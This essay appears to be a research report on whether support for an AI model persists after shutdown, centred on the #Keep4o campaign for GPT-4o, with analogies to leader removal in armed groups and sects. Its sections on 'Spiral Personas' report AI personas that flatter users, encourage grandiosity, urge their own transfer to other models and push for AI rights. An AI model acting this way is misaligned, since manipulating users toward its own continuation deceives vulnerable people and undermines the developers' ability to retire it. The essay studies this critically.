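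The program found reasons to keep GPT-4o in 22,879 posts and, in a separate pass, specific demands in 27,560. A post could give more than one reason or make more than one demand, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The two lists in the table are independent.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share | Demand | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or a continuing relationship | 37% | OpenAI should explain itself or take responsibility | 46% |
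| The style and quality of its replies | 31% | Restore or keep access | 42% |
| Users' rights | 29% | Stop interfering with the model's behaviour | 21% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% | Let users decide which model they use | 20% |
| Public value or social ethics | 25% | Stop stigmatising users | 13% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% | Respect the rights and welfare of users or AIs | 12% |
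| | | Handle replacements fairly | 12% |
| | | Preserve the model or allow independent use | 4% |
| | | Compensate users | 1% |

The most common reason people gave was a relationship with the model, and the most common demand was for OpenAI to answer for its conduct, but the two mostly appeared in different posts. Of the posts with that demand, 38% cited users' rights and only 9% cited a relationship. Of the posts calling for rights and welfare, 41% cited a relationship.

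So many demands were aimed at the company that part of the support probably does not depend on contact with GPT-4o. The demands are weaker evidence about people than about posts, because the same person might write about a lost companion in one post and a broken promise in another. And more than half the posts made no explicit demand.

How far to trust these shares depends on the labels. Wu had five language models and one person classify the reasons in a sample of 200 posts, then measured their agreement with a statistic called kappa:

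$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of posts on which two coders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 85% of posts and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is about 0.63. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa between the person and the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 for personal support to 0.80 for the lack of an alternative, and was 0.62 for trust and relationships, the largest category.

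That is reasonable agreement for short, emotional posts in many languages, but the check compares the person's labels with the majority label from five models, whereas GPT-4o mini alone produced the published results. Wu has not yet run the same tests on the themes or the demands, so the figure of 46% for accountability rests on labels that nobody has systematically checked. Wu plans to run those tests and, if another model proves better, to recode all the posts. OpenAI will remove GPT-4o mini from the API on the same day as GPT-4o, so the original coding can be repeated only until then.

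An earlier version of the results shows how much the counts can depend on labelling. In May 2026 the #Keep4o Community (2026) sent OpenAI a case file that included an analysis of 61,846 posts from the same eight months. In that analysis, 2,551 posts, or 18% of those giving a reason, cited the failure of substitutes. Wu's figure in August was 6,448, or 28%. The count for trusted relationships was 4,951 in the case file and 8,403 in Wu's paper, although the share barely changed. The two analyses evidently used the same posts, so the labelling must have changed, and Wu does describe a second pass to find cases that the first had missed. Relationships come first in both versions, and that ranking is probably more reliable than any of the counts. The campaign had the data three months before Wu's paper, so Wu may have ties to it, and an independent recoding would be useful.

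### Counting the people who stayed

OpenAI did not say how many users it was counting when it reported that 0.1% still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) applied the figure to an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000 people, far fewer than the 800,000 implied by a total of 800 million users. The movement objects that most ChatGPT users had free accounts and could not choose GPT-4o. This is a good reason not to treat 0.1% as the share of users who preferred the model, though it does not change how many were using it.

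Wu's 6,270 accounts equal only about 6% of even the smaller estimate of people who still used GPT-4o every day, so most of those users never appeared in the campaign on X. Some may have complained elsewhere or in private. Others may have switched to another model and thought no more about it. Nobody has surveyed them, though they could best show whether support fades when contact ends.

The main petition on Change.org asks OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available in ChatGPT and the API. It began in April 2025, before the first removal. It had nearly 21,000 signatures just after the second removal, according to TechRadar's *On l'a perdu* (2026), and 23,930 on 11 October, when ITHome's report appeared. People rarely withdraw a signature, so the total would have gone up even if almost everyone had lost interest.

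The rate of signing is more informative. The petition gained roughly 70 signatures a day in its first ten months and about 12 a day in the eight months after the removal. A simple model shows how little the total reveals about current support. Suppose all 21,000 signers were active supporters in mid-February, $n$ new ones joined each day, and people lost interest at a constant rate after an average of $\tau$ days. The number still active after $t$ days would be

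$$A(t) = 21{,}000\,e^{-t/\tau} + n\tau\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

With $n = 12$ and $t = 240$, about 1,100 supporters would still be active in October if they stayed active for 60 days on average, and about 13,000 if they stayed active for a year on average. The petition would have had 23,930 signatures either way. The new signatures are slight evidence that shutting down an AI wins it supporters, since some people first signed after the model had gone from the app. However, they may have been old users who had only just found the petition.

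Two petitions to release GPT-4o's weights together have roughly 6% as many signatures as the main petition. *Save GPT-4o*, which went up on 2 February, had 472 by October. *Open Source GPT-4o* presents the model as assistive technology for neurodivergent people, and *999*, an undated update to that petition by Damore, gives its count as "999+". Most supporters seem to have wanted GPT-4o back where they had used it, as one would expect if their support depended on contact with it. But the main petition also had a ten-month head start and much more press coverage, so the gap exaggerates the difference in demand.

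Smaller numbers of people did things that took more effort. On 28 February, thirty-odd supporters held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, with placards, several hundred paper cranes and messages about how GPT-4o had helped in users' daily lives. On 13 May, the second anniversary of the model's launch, fans showed a birthday video on a rented screen in Times Square, as TechRadar's *OpenAI a tourné la page GPT-4o* (2026) reported. The vigil's turnout is a poor measure of the movement's size, because members were posting in 38 languages and most were presumably far from San Francisco. The Times Square video shows that three months after the removal some people were still willing to spend money on GPT-4o and able to organise an event together, but it doesn't show how many.

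Developers have reacted quietly to the end of API access. On OpenAI's developer forum, a thread complaining that the January shutdown broke the notice policy had 200 views and no replies by late November. A thread by someone who feared that retiring an image model would spoil the look of a game had 21 replies. Most developers probably treat GPT-4o as one component among several and stop needing it once they have something that does the same job. The forum shows little about the movement, which gathers mainly on X and Reddit.

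### From "bring it back" to "do not delete it"

According to ITHome, the campaign has asked for less and less. In August 2025 supporters wanted GPT-4o back. In September they wanted OpenAI to stop substituting other models for it, and in February a petition asked the company to release the weights for non-commercial research. At the end of July 2026 the opensource4o coalition, led by the Austrian digital-rights organisation, called for the weights of the March 2025 version to be released under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use and modify the files, even commercially. The coalition argued that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a low risk in cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy in its own safety report of August 2024. If OpenAI would not release the weights, the coalition wanted a public promise not to delete the model.

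Several groups have wanted different things at the same time. In its press release of 10 February, the movement was already demanding both restored access and the release of the weights. In the May case file, campaigners went back to asking for access, proposing that OpenAI either restore GPT-4o for paying users or sell a "Legacy Tier" with a daily limit on use. The main petition to bring the model back to ChatGPT is still open. The more modest requests may come from new people rather than from old campaigners who have lowered their hopes.

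Releasing the weights is also a larger concession than restoring access, in that OpenAI could put GPT-4o back in the app and remove it again a year later, but it could never recall published weights. The campaigner BlueBeba, who proposed an "archival" release on 7 October, stressed how little OpenAI would have to do. He asked for the trained model without its training data, methods or internal tools, which he compared to asking for a finished dish without the recipe. OpenAI would not have to keep running the model, but it would lose all control over who ran it and for what.

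Of these demands, only a promise not to delete GPT-4o would cost OpenAI almost nothing. It would also give supporters no contact with the model. According to ITHome, they do not necessarily need to see GPT-4o again and only want to know that it still exists somewhere. If people kept campaigning for that alone, it would be strong evidence that support is not mostly attachment to something they can talk to. But the coalition asked for the promise as a fallback, and supporters can also still hope for the model's return while its weights are stored.

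The coalition's part in the campaign fits the third view better than the others. A digital-rights organisation has its own reasons to want published weights and can keep asking for them even if none of its staff miss GPT-4o. Few of the original campaigners seem to have shared this priority, since Wu reports only 976 posts that called for preservation or independent use and 11,613 that asked for access. But those posts were written before April 2026, while the removal was still recent and many people may have expected OpenAI to give way again.

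OpenAI had not answered the coalition by October. BlueBeba's proposal is not yet evidence that support can continue without contact, because he was still talking to GPT-4o by live video that same week. If he is still campaigning a few months after API access ends in January, that will be much better evidence.

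## Whether followers move to another AI, a copy or a general cause

A supporter of GPT-4o who stops campaigning may have lost interest in AI, or she may have moved to a companion on another model. Suppose that an AI with 10,000 supporters is removed, and within six months 6,000 of them become attached to a rival. If they would otherwise have stayed, the shutdown reduced the AI's support by 6,000 people on the counterfactual measure $\Delta$. But those people still support an AI, and they may campaign again when a company retires that one.

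People who lose an AI they supported can shift their support to another AI they value for itself, to an imitation of the one they lost, or to a cause that doesn't depend on any one model, such as rights for all AIs. The easiest way to tell these outcomes apart is to ask what supporters would do if circumstances changed again.

| Where support goes | If the original AI came back | If the new AI were withdrawn too |
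|---|---|---|
| Transfer to another AI | Many would stay with the new one | They would miss the new one |
| Imitation of the old AI | Most would go back to the original | They would try again on a third model |
| General cause | They would keep campaigning | They would keep campaigning |

The Replika users who stayed with Soulmate after Replika gave in had transferred their attachment to another companion app. The man who rebuilt his Soulmate companion from saved answers was making an imitation. A person can also do more than one of these things at once, such as talking to a copy of GPT-4o and signing petitions about AI rights.

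### What Lopez found on Reddit

The best-known description of AI characters moving between models is Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Lopez read through hundreds of accounts, possibly thousands, mostly on Reddit, looking for people who posted on behalf of an AI that claimed to be self-aware. She worked by hand, in case an AI assistant corrupted the record, and had logged 115 cases by September 2025. She calls the characters Spiral Personas because many of them wrote constantly about spirals and recursion.

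Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and only a few until the start of April, when they multiplied. Most began on GPT-4o. That model had been out for nearly a year, so she suspects that OpenAI's update of 27 March triggered the increase. Users often credited the update of 10 April, which let ChatGPT remember past chats, but the increase began slightly before it.

In a typical case, a user came to believe in April that ChatGPT had "awakened". In May the user introduced the persona on Reddit with a long manifesto, mostly in the AI's words, and began to call the two of them a "dyad". In June the user started a project, such as founding a forum or campaigning for AI rights. By July the AI was writing nearly everything the account posted, and some users pasted in each other's replies so that their personas could converse. Activity declined in August, around the time OpenAI first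 removed GPT-4o, and many people went back to posting about their old interests. Lopez says the timing varied a lot and that she ordered the stages partly for the sake of the story.

Her two accounts differ on how often users started a project. In September 2025 she called it "a very consistent development", but in a shorter version published in March 2026, CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, she put it at about 30% of cases. That would be about 35 people if the base is the 115 cases she had logged earlier. If most users never started a project, the typical follower of a Spiral Persona only talked to it and posted about it.

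One observer decided which of these public posts counted as cases, and she interviewed none of the people who wrote them. The users were also unusual. The strongest predictors she noticed were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or neurodivergence, brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. To her surprise, using AI for romantic roleplay was not among them, so her cases may be a poor guide to the people who missed GPT-4o as a companion.

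Nobody knows how many people had such experiences and never posted about them. Lopez guessed that there were between 2,000 and 10,000 cases in all. That is between one in 400,000 and one in 80,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users. One commenter replied that most people write little or nothing online, and that if the same was true of the affected users, there could be more than a million of them. Lopez's guess is reasonable only if the personas made people much more eager to post.

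### Whether a persona can change models

Users spread these characters in two ways. A *seed* is a prompt of a paragraph or two that tends to bring out this type of persona in a new conversation. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half worked. A *spore* is a collection of information about a particular persona that a user can give to another model so that the character reappears there. Users mostly made spores for their own use, though some published them.

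According to CivAI, users successfully moved personas to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude. Lopez writes that the persona itself often seems to have suggested the move. One commenter on her essay described carrying the same character to several companies' models, but said that models that reason at length before answering tended to drop it. The commenter also reported being close to manic for months during this time, so the comment is weak evidence that the character was the same.

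If a companion is still the same AI after its user moves it from GPT-4o to another model, removing GPT-4o did not switch it off. Lopez thinks the persona is the agent and the model is more like the material it runs on. On that view, a user who moved a companion to Claude would still be in contact with it, and it would have kept its following because it had survived. The control argument, that an AI nobody is running can't direct its supporters, would not apply, because the persona would be running on another company's computers and could still tell its user what to do.

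However, a spore contains only text, and the new model must supply the rest. Another commenter compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that cause disease by making other proteins misfold. A prion carries very little information, because the other proteins could already take that shape. Similarly, a seed might only trigger a tendency that the new model already has. Anthropic had found that two copies of Claude Opus 4 talking to each other tended to drift into spiritual themes, sometimes with rows of spiral symbols. A spiral-themed persona that appears on Claude may therefore come more from Claude than from anything the user brought from ChatGPT.

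Researchers could test this while developers can still reach GPT-4o. They could show users unlabelled replies from their original persona, the same persona after its move to the new model, and a stranger's persona on the new model. If users could pick out their own persona after the move, some of its distinctive traits had carried over. If they couldn't tell it from the stranger's, they had probably transferred their attachment to a new character that kept the old name.

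Changing models can also end support. CivAI quotes a user who believed for six months that ChatGPT might be conscious, then tried Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was much more sceptical. When the user went back to ChatGPT and asked whether any of it had been real, it replied that it had been trying to please. Lopez suspects this answer was also flattery, but the user had stopped believing.

### Parasites or altruists

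Lopez compares the relationship between user and persona to symbiosis, which becomes parasitism when it harms the user, usually by reinforcing false beliefs. She doesn't think the AI has to intend this, since a tapeworm intends nothing. The commenter nostalgebraist objected that the comparison leaves out what the users believe. Someone who thinks a sentient being is in trouble has a good reason to post its appeals and neglect other interests. If the belief is false, their behavior is misguided altruism, which people choose, unlike an infection. He likened her essay to a description of Christians that treats the Bible as an infectious text and never mentions that they think it is true.

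Lopez agreed that most users were acting out of altruism and curiosity, but she did not think this settled the matter, because an ant infected with a mind-altering fungus might also feel happy and want to share the feeling. She added that the personas encouraged an inflated sense of importance by telling people that a new era was beginning and that they were among the first to see it. Other commenters thought the personas had found people who already felt that way.

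The two accounts differ on what should happen when a model is no longer available. If the users are altruists, their support should depend on whether they still believe that a being needs help. They might try to rescue it by moving it to another model, or campaign for all AIs, and a good argument could make them stop. If the relationship depends on constant reinforcement, support should weaken once the flattery stops, even if nobody has argued with the users. The drop in activity in August 2025 fits the second account better, while the user who gave up after talking to Claude fits the first. A survey could help by asking people who had stopped whether they still thought the AI was conscious.

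Others have tried to derive testable predictions from parasite biology. Parasites tend to specialise in one way of spreading, so personas that spread through Reddit posts should grow different from those that depend on long private relationships. Features that help a persona survive a change of model, such as asking for continuity or calling for AI rights, should become more common, while spirals and alchemical symbols should be easier to lose. If companies start to filter out the known signs, versions without them should appear within months. On this account, even a persona that sincerely wanted to help its user could be part of a harmful pattern, because what spreads need not match what the persona says it wants.

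Late 2026 was the suggested time to check the first of these predictions. If the personas still looked much alike by then, selection between them was probably weak. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the personas. There are two reasons to expect weak selection. A few thousand people copying texts over days or weeks produce few generations of copies, and companies change their models far more by training them than users do by sharing prompts.

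The prediction about AI rights matters most for what happens to a persona's followers. If the appeals for rights outlast the spirals, the longest-lasting support for a persona will be those appeals, which are the part least specific to it.

### Whether the persona communities shrank

By March 2026, CivAI had reported that about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking had stopped posting this sort of material since August. She appears to have checked in December, when paying users could still choose GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so her check can't show the effect of the model's removal in February. A moderator of r/ControlProblem, a Reddit forum about AI safety, also thought such submissions had fallen, to between a third and a half of their earlier level, but had not counted them.

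Some decline was bound to happen because Lopez picked these accounts while they were active. New people could also have replaced those who stopped, and a check on old accounts would miss them. It would also miss people who had stopped posting but still talked to their persona every day. In September 2025 Lopez thought the number of cases was still growing, though more slowly than before August, and at least some seemed to have begun after GPT-4o's first removal.

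There seems to be no count for the months after February. A useful one would sample the same forums each month, record new and continuing accounts, and note which model each persona was running on. If numbers fell on every model, that would suggest support was ending, whereas a fall on ChatGPT and a rise on Claude or Gemini would suggest it was moving.

The groups were also weak to begin with. Lopez found many forums with about ten subscribers, where only the founder posted. The users were mostly absorbed in their own AI and rarely wrote about anybody else's, so they had little reason to stay together once their personas had gone.

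### Substitutes for GPT-4o

People who want GPT-4o back have several ways to get something like it. The closest is an app that sends their messages to GPT-4o through the API. Its users are still talking to the same AI, so their continued interest isn't evidence of whether people keep supporting an AI they can no longer talk to. Such an app will lose the model when OpenAI removes it from the API in January 2027.

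Users can imitate an AI companion on a different model by giving that model instructions and samples of old conversations. Those with more skill can train a freely available model on saved chats. Instructions can easily restore the companion's name, shared memories and favourite phrases, but they less reliably reproduce habits that came from the original model's training. If the imitation runs on a model stored on the user's own computer, no company can withdraw it.

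In *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, a developer of apps with lasting characters also complained about the replacements, telling OpenAI that the suggested models refused more requests, used a narrower range of words and structured their answers less predictably. The developer gave no figures, but such differences might make an imitation fail, because a character who keeps the same memories but starts refusing to continue a familiar story will not seem like the same character.

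Some users judged substitutes by their practical usefulness. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* quotes one user who called the model "a vital accessibility aid" and another, recovering from a chronic illness, who called it "a lifeline". Another model could provide this practical help. Even an attached user may accept a substitute, as the one who moved a companion to Kindroid did. Complaints can't show how often this happens, because people who switch happily rarely post under #keep4o.

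Someone can also keep a persona without running it. Lopez invites people who still care about an AI, but want to leave an unhealthy relationship with it, to send her the persona's description. She archives the descriptions and hopes to run the personas together if she gets funding. A user could then stop supporting a persona entirely while Lopez, a researcher who thinks most such relationships are harmful, keeps what she needs to bring it back, or at least to copy it.

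### From one model to a cause

The "AI Bill of Rights" that CivAI reproduces from Reddit lists ten rights, including existence, memory and sanctuary, and names no model. A cause like this doesn't need a particular model, but its supporters may still need some chatbot to write their appeals. Lopez found that AIs had written most of the text in posts like the Reddit one, and the OpenAI employee known as roon complained that many of the private messages asking him to bring GPT-4o back were clearly written by GPT-4o. People who write their own letters and hold their own meetings are better evidence that support could continue without an AI.

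Petitions for GPT-4o differ in how much they ask for beyond GPT-4o itself. *Let Users Choose*, which has 693 signatures, argues that users should be able to pick their model but asks only for GPT-4o as an option in ChatGPT. *Save GPT-4o* asks OpenAI to save the whole "4-series". Xing Ying's *Preserve GPT-4o as Global AI Heritage*, which has 1,233 signatures, calls for a Global AI Legacy Fund and appeals to the United Nations, the European Union and UNESCO. Such a fund could preserve other models later, though the petition presents GPT-4o as the reason to create it.

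The fund attracted more signatures than the narrower request in *Let Users Choose*, but both drew far fewer than the main petition to keep GPT-4o available, which has nearly 24,000. Differences in the petitions' ages and publicity could explain all of these gaps, so the totals do not show whether supporters prefer a general cause. Better evidence would be the number of people who signed for GPT-4o and also signed a petition about a model they had never used.

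The argument shows at least one sign of spreading to another company's model. In *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user asks Google to keep Gemini 2.5 Pro and compares its treatment to GPT-4o's. The user accuses both companies of encouraging people to rely on a model and then taking it away, and argues that disabled, neurodivergent and older people suffer most. GPT-4o's supporters had already made largely the same complaints.

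The post looks like a general complaint about how companies retire models, applied to a new case. The writer hasn't transferred an attachment from GPT-4o to Gemini, because they say that Gemini 2.5 Pro has no substitute either. They mention many other people who want to keep the model but don't count them, and the only reply on the page sympathises and recommends Google's feedback form. The post is good evidence that people can apply the same argument to another model, but weak evidence of a movement.

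The same post reports that #Keep4o appears among the written submissions to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the post, "Exybris" argued in one submission that policymakers undervalue users' first-hand experience because they favour people with institutional backing, technical credentials and connections. The post doesn't explain who or what Exybris is. It seems to be the only public account of the submission, so it is hard to tell how much Exybris was asking for GPT-4o itself and how much for a say in decisions about AI generally.

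According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations received 1,532 written submissions from individuals and organisations, so sending one did not require a large following or bring official backing. But the submission shows that at least one person was willing to take the matter beyond OpenAI, months after ChatGPT's users had lost the model.

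The next Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, nearly four months after the planned end of GPT-4o's API access. A submission asking for long notice periods and a right to preserve any retired model would suggest that the campaign had become a general cause. Success would then do little for GPT-4o, the model the campaign began with. A rule requiring companies to give a year's notice before retiring a model would come too late for GPT-4o, though it would help users of Gemini and its successors.

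## How human movements fare when they lose their leader

GPT-4o left ChatGPT less than a year ago, which is too recent to show whether its following will last. Human movements have a much longer record. The best data is on armed groups, because governments have killed or captured their leaders hundreds of times in the hope that the groups would fall apart. Political scientists call this *leadership decapitation*, and they disagree about it in much the same way that people disagree about shutting down an AI. Some think a group collapses without its leader, while others think it gains martyrs and recruits.

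### Three studies of armed groups

Jenna Jordan, a political scientist, published a large study in 2009 and summarised it after Osama bin Laden's death, in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Can al-Qa`ida Survive Bin Ladin's Death?* Two rival studies appeared side by side in the journal International Security in 2012: Bryan Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* and Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?*

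| Study | Sample | What it measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 298 cases of leadership targeting, 1945–2004 | Whether the group collapsed | 53% of groups that lost a leader collapsed, against 70% of the rest |
| Price | 207 terrorist groups, 1970–2008 | How long the group kept up its attacks | Groups that lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end |
| Johnston | 118 attempts on leaders in 90 campaigns against insurgents, 1975–2003 | Whether the campaign ended that year, and who won | A successful attempt made an end 27 percentage points likelier than a failed one, and a government victory 32 points likelier |

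Jordan concluded that removing a leader rarely ends a group and can even prolong its life. But her main comparison would tend to favour that conclusion even if removal had no effect. The longer a group lasts, the more time the government has to catch its leader, so long-lived groups will be over-represented among those that lost one.

Suppose that groups end at a constant rate of 0.1 a year and lose their leaders, independently, at the same rate. If researchers follow each group for its first 20 years, they will find that about 76% of the groups that lost a leader have ended, against 96% of those that did not. Removal has no effect in this example, yet the gap is 20 points, a little more than Jordan's 17. Her comparisons within age bands have less of this bias. Among groups under 20 years old, she found removal 7% less effective than doing nothing, but a band that wide could still leave some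 of the bias in place.

Price avoided this with a survival model, which compares groups that have already lost a leader with groups of the same age that have not. His multiplier varies because he tried different assumptions about how long the effect lasts, from a single year to the rest of the group's existence. Only 40 of the 131 groups that lost a leader ended within two years of the loss.

Governments might find it easier to catch the leaders of groups that are already failing, so Price looked at leaders who died of illness or in accidents. Their groups were about 2.5 times as likely to end as groups without such a loss. This is modest support for the idea that losing a leader makes a group more likely to end, because there were at most 16 such deaths and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

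Johnston compared successful attempts on leaders with failed ones. In 1916 American agents poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, but he drank at least half of it and was only mildly ill. Eighty years later, according to Johnston, Russian agents hid explosives in a car meant for the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev, but his plans changed and he took another. If luck of this kind decides which attempts succeed, the groups whose leaders escaped show roughly what would have happened to the other groups had their leaders escaped too. Of the three studies, this one comes closest to the counterfactual comparison that a study of an AI's shutdown would need.

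Johnston studied 118 attempts to remove insurgent leaders, of which 46 succeeded. Insurgents made fewer attacks after a successful attempt, though the difference was clear only once he accounted for the region and the method used. He also compared years in which an attempt failed with similar years without an attempt, and found no detectable difference in how campaigns ended. That counts against the idea that attacking a leader provokes a backlash whether or not the leader dies.

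### What counts as the end of a group

The 1992 capture of Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path in Peru, shows that whether removing a leader works depends on how success is defined. Johnston writes that the capture crippled the group's bid for power. Jordan writes in her 2019 book *Leadership Decapitation* that the organisation withstood it but was in decline by 1999, after losing many members and much of its administrative structure. Both can be right, because a group can lose any real chance of taking over a country and still exist.

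The book again finds that large, religious and separatist groups tend to survive. It also finds that removing the top leader is more likely to stop a group's activity than removing someone else in its upper ranks. Price and Johnston counted only top leaders, so some of the disagreement may come from which leaders each study counted. Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, objected that counting only top leaders could bias Johnston's results towards success, because they may play a more critical role in insurgent groups.

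The choice of groups also affects the results. Price mostly left out groups with fewer than four attacks or no killings. Minor groups often disappear before any government looks for their leader, so a sample with many of them will show a high rate of collapse among groups that never lost a leader. In Price's sample, 58% of the groups that kept their leaders had ended by 2008, compared with 71% of those that lost one. This gap is the reverse of Jordan's, even before any statistical modelling.

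Price and Jordan also disagree about how long to wait before judging the effect of removing a leader. Jordan counted a removal as successful only if the group collapsed within two years, which Price compares to judging chemotherapy by its side effects in the first weeks. Jordan replies that if a group declines ten years after losing its leader, something else may be responsible. More than half of the endings in Price's data came after the first two years, so her objection applies to much of his evidence, though his comparison with groups of the same age partly answers it.

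None of these studies counted supporters. Price treated a group as finished once it had gone two years without an attack, even if it had as many sympathisers as before. Jordan writes that outrage over Israel's killing of two Hamas leaders in 2004 increased the group's support among Palestinians. Hamas won the legislative elections of 2006, though other events could explain that victory. Jordan also grants that Israel's killings of key leaders may have made Hamas's attacks less deadly, though the number of operations rose over time. Losing a leader can apparently make an organisation less capable while increasing the number of people who sympathise with it.

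This is the main difficulty in using the studies to choose between the first two views of an AI's following. Johnston and Price give fairly good evidence that armed groups often fight less or stop fighting after losing their leaders. A campaign for an AI might similarly become less active after a shutdown, even while more people came to think the company had behaved badly.

### Age, administration and local support

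Price and Jordan agree that young groups are the most vulnerable. In Price's model, losing a leader multiplies a group's risk of ending by

$$m(t) = e^{2.17 - 0.073t}$$

where $t$ is the group's age in years. The multiplier is nearly 9 at the start, about 4 after ten years and about 2 after twenty. Price says there may be no effect at all by twenty years, but his formula does not reach 1 until about thirty, so he probably means that the remaining effect is too uncertain to distinguish from none. Johnston found that removal may work better in older campaigns, because losing a leader can break the morale of people who have fought for a long time. But he divided campaigns only at ten years, and Jordan suspects that a finer division would have changed the result.

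The #keep4o campaign was about six months old in February 2026. Price's and Jordan's findings suggest that a group that young would have been unusually fragile. The multiplier can't be applied to people who post on X, but the reason older groups last might still apply. Older groups have had time to settle who does what and to survive earlier crises. A campaign for a model that had been in use for 15 years would probably have had more time for both.

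Jordan attributes much of the advantage of age to bureaucracy. If a group has written rules, an administrative staff and a clear chain of command, its members know who takes over. Price argues that terrorist leaders avoid building such systems because written records help the police and a capable deputy may stage a coup. Guzmán, for example, prepared nobody to command in his absence. Jordan answers that al-Qaeda in Iraq developed bureaucratic traits despite the danger, and that Weber's routinisation can happen in terrorist groups too.

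Support from the surrounding population also helps a movement survive the loss of its leader, because it supplies money, recruits and places to hide. Hamas ran schools and social services, so many Palestinians had reasons to value it whoever led it. Jordan thinks religious and separatist groups resist the loss of leaders because local communities keep their beliefs alive. Price finds that religious groups generally last longer than nationalist ones but are almost five times as likely to end after losing a leader, perhaps because members rely on the leader to interpret the group's goals. Johnston found no reliable difference between communist insurgencies and others, or between separatist insurgencies and others.

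The effect of size is equally disputed. Jordan found that removing leaders rarely worked against groups with more than 500 members, whereas Price found that size made no difference. How long an AI's following has existed and whether it has officers and rules should therefore be better guides to what will happen to it than its size.

### Religious movements after their founders

Armed groups are under constant attack, so religious movements may better show the effect of losing a leader by itself. The Mormon church survived the loss of Joseph Smith, who founded it in 1830 and was killed by a mob in 1844. Several men claimed to be his successor. Most members eventually followed Brigham Young, the head of the church's council of twelve apostles, to what is now Utah, and the church has millions of members today. Young already held an office that members recognised, which gave him an advantage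 over rivals who relied on a personal revelation or a family tie.

The Solar Temple combined Christian mysticism about the Holy Grail and the Knights Templar with ideas from ancient Egypt, folk medicine and a belief in ecological catastrophe. Price writes that the group ceased to exist after its leader killed himself. In his view, followers had depended on the leader to explain such a complicated set of beliefs. But dozens of members died with the leadership in 1994, so the group's end is poor evidence of what happens when a movement loses only its leader.

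Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese group with similarly elaborate beliefs, falls between the two. After police arrested its leader, it renamed itself Aleph, and according to Price its membership fell by more than 90% during the 1990s. Losing its leader was again only one of several setbacks. Members had released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, which gave everyone else a strong reason to leave or never join. Still, a small group carried on. If an AI's following shrank by 90% after shutdown, the remaining tenth might be the most committed and the hardest to persuade, even though most people would say the shutdown had worked.

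Famous cases can't show how often movements survive. People remember the Mormons because they lasted and the Solar Temple because of how it ended, but a small sect that quietly broke up after its leader died leaves little trace. Langdon and two colleagues compared 19 religious, guerrilla and revolutionary groups from 1750 to 2004, including the Mormons, and concluded that a change of leader did not generally threaten a group's survival. Price objects that the sample was tiny and that the groups had little in common. Every group also had more than 100 members, so the sample excludes many of the movements most likely to fail.

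### *When Prophecy Fails*

A well-known study seemed to show that a group can become more eager to win converts after its prophecy fails. Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, predicted that a great flood would come in December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter sent observers to join the group in secret. They expected that committed believers, faced with clear proof that they were wrong, would try harder to convert other people, since each new convert would make the belief seem more reasonable. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that the believers did this.

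*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), by the independent scholar Thomas Kelly, gives a very different account. Kelly says that Martin recanted, her group dissolved and its efforts to find converts stopped. He also accuses the researchers of serious misconduct, including faking psychic messages and interfering in a child welfare investigation. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and, according to Kelly, later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax of the study. If so, *When Prophecy Fails* partly describes what believers did when the observers encouraged them.

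According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, Kelly worked from press reports of the time, notes by one of the original researchers, and evidence about the members' later lives. In a passage that the blog Skeptophilia quotes, he also writes that later researchers who observed groups with failed prophecies generally could not reproduce the finding. One early example is Hardyck and Braden's 1962 study of a Pentecostal group that had predicted an apocalypse. Kelly has published a second article on the subject, *Failed prophecies are fatal*.

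The Debrief reports that not everyone accepts that Kelly's evidence overturns the theory of *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people may reduce by changing one of them. The theory also rests on experiments. In a 1959 study by Festinger and James Carlsmith, people who received $1 for telling somebody that a dull task was interesting later rated the task as more enjoyable than people who received $20 did. Kelly's discoveries about Martin's group don't affect that result, though the result doesn't show that disappointed believers seek converts.

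Writers can still cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) for its hypothesis, the failed prediction and its influence on the theory. Without records that answer Kelly's criticisms, however, it isn't good evidence that disappointment makes a movement grow. Even if its account were accurate, it would cover only one small group whose leader was still present.

Some supporters of the campaign for GPT-4o expect OpenAI to give way, as it did in August 2025. The book's hypothesis predicts that if the company deletes the weights instead, the most committed supporters will start recruiting harder. The experiments on reactance suggest instead that people will begin to accept the loss once they think it is certain. Without Martin's group as its leading example, the book's prediction has much less evidence to support it.

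Martin's change of mind may also have mattered more than the flood's failure to arrive, since followers find it hard to continue in a leader's name after she says she was wrong. The campaign for GPT-4o seems less vulnerable to this because, by the movement's account, supporters carried on while the model was under instructions to welcome its replacement.

### Whether GPT-4o resembles a leader

Price thinks terrorist groups depend heavily on their leaders because the groups are violent, secretive and held together by values more than by money. A campaign such as #keep4o is also held together by values, but it is peaceful and legal, so it can publish its plans, elect officers and keep records of its decisions, which should help it through the loss of a leader. Removing a militant leader is often part of a wider military campaign, whereas OpenAI withdrew a product and left its users free to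 organise. Studies of armed groups therefore probably overstate how much a shutdown would weaken an AI's following.

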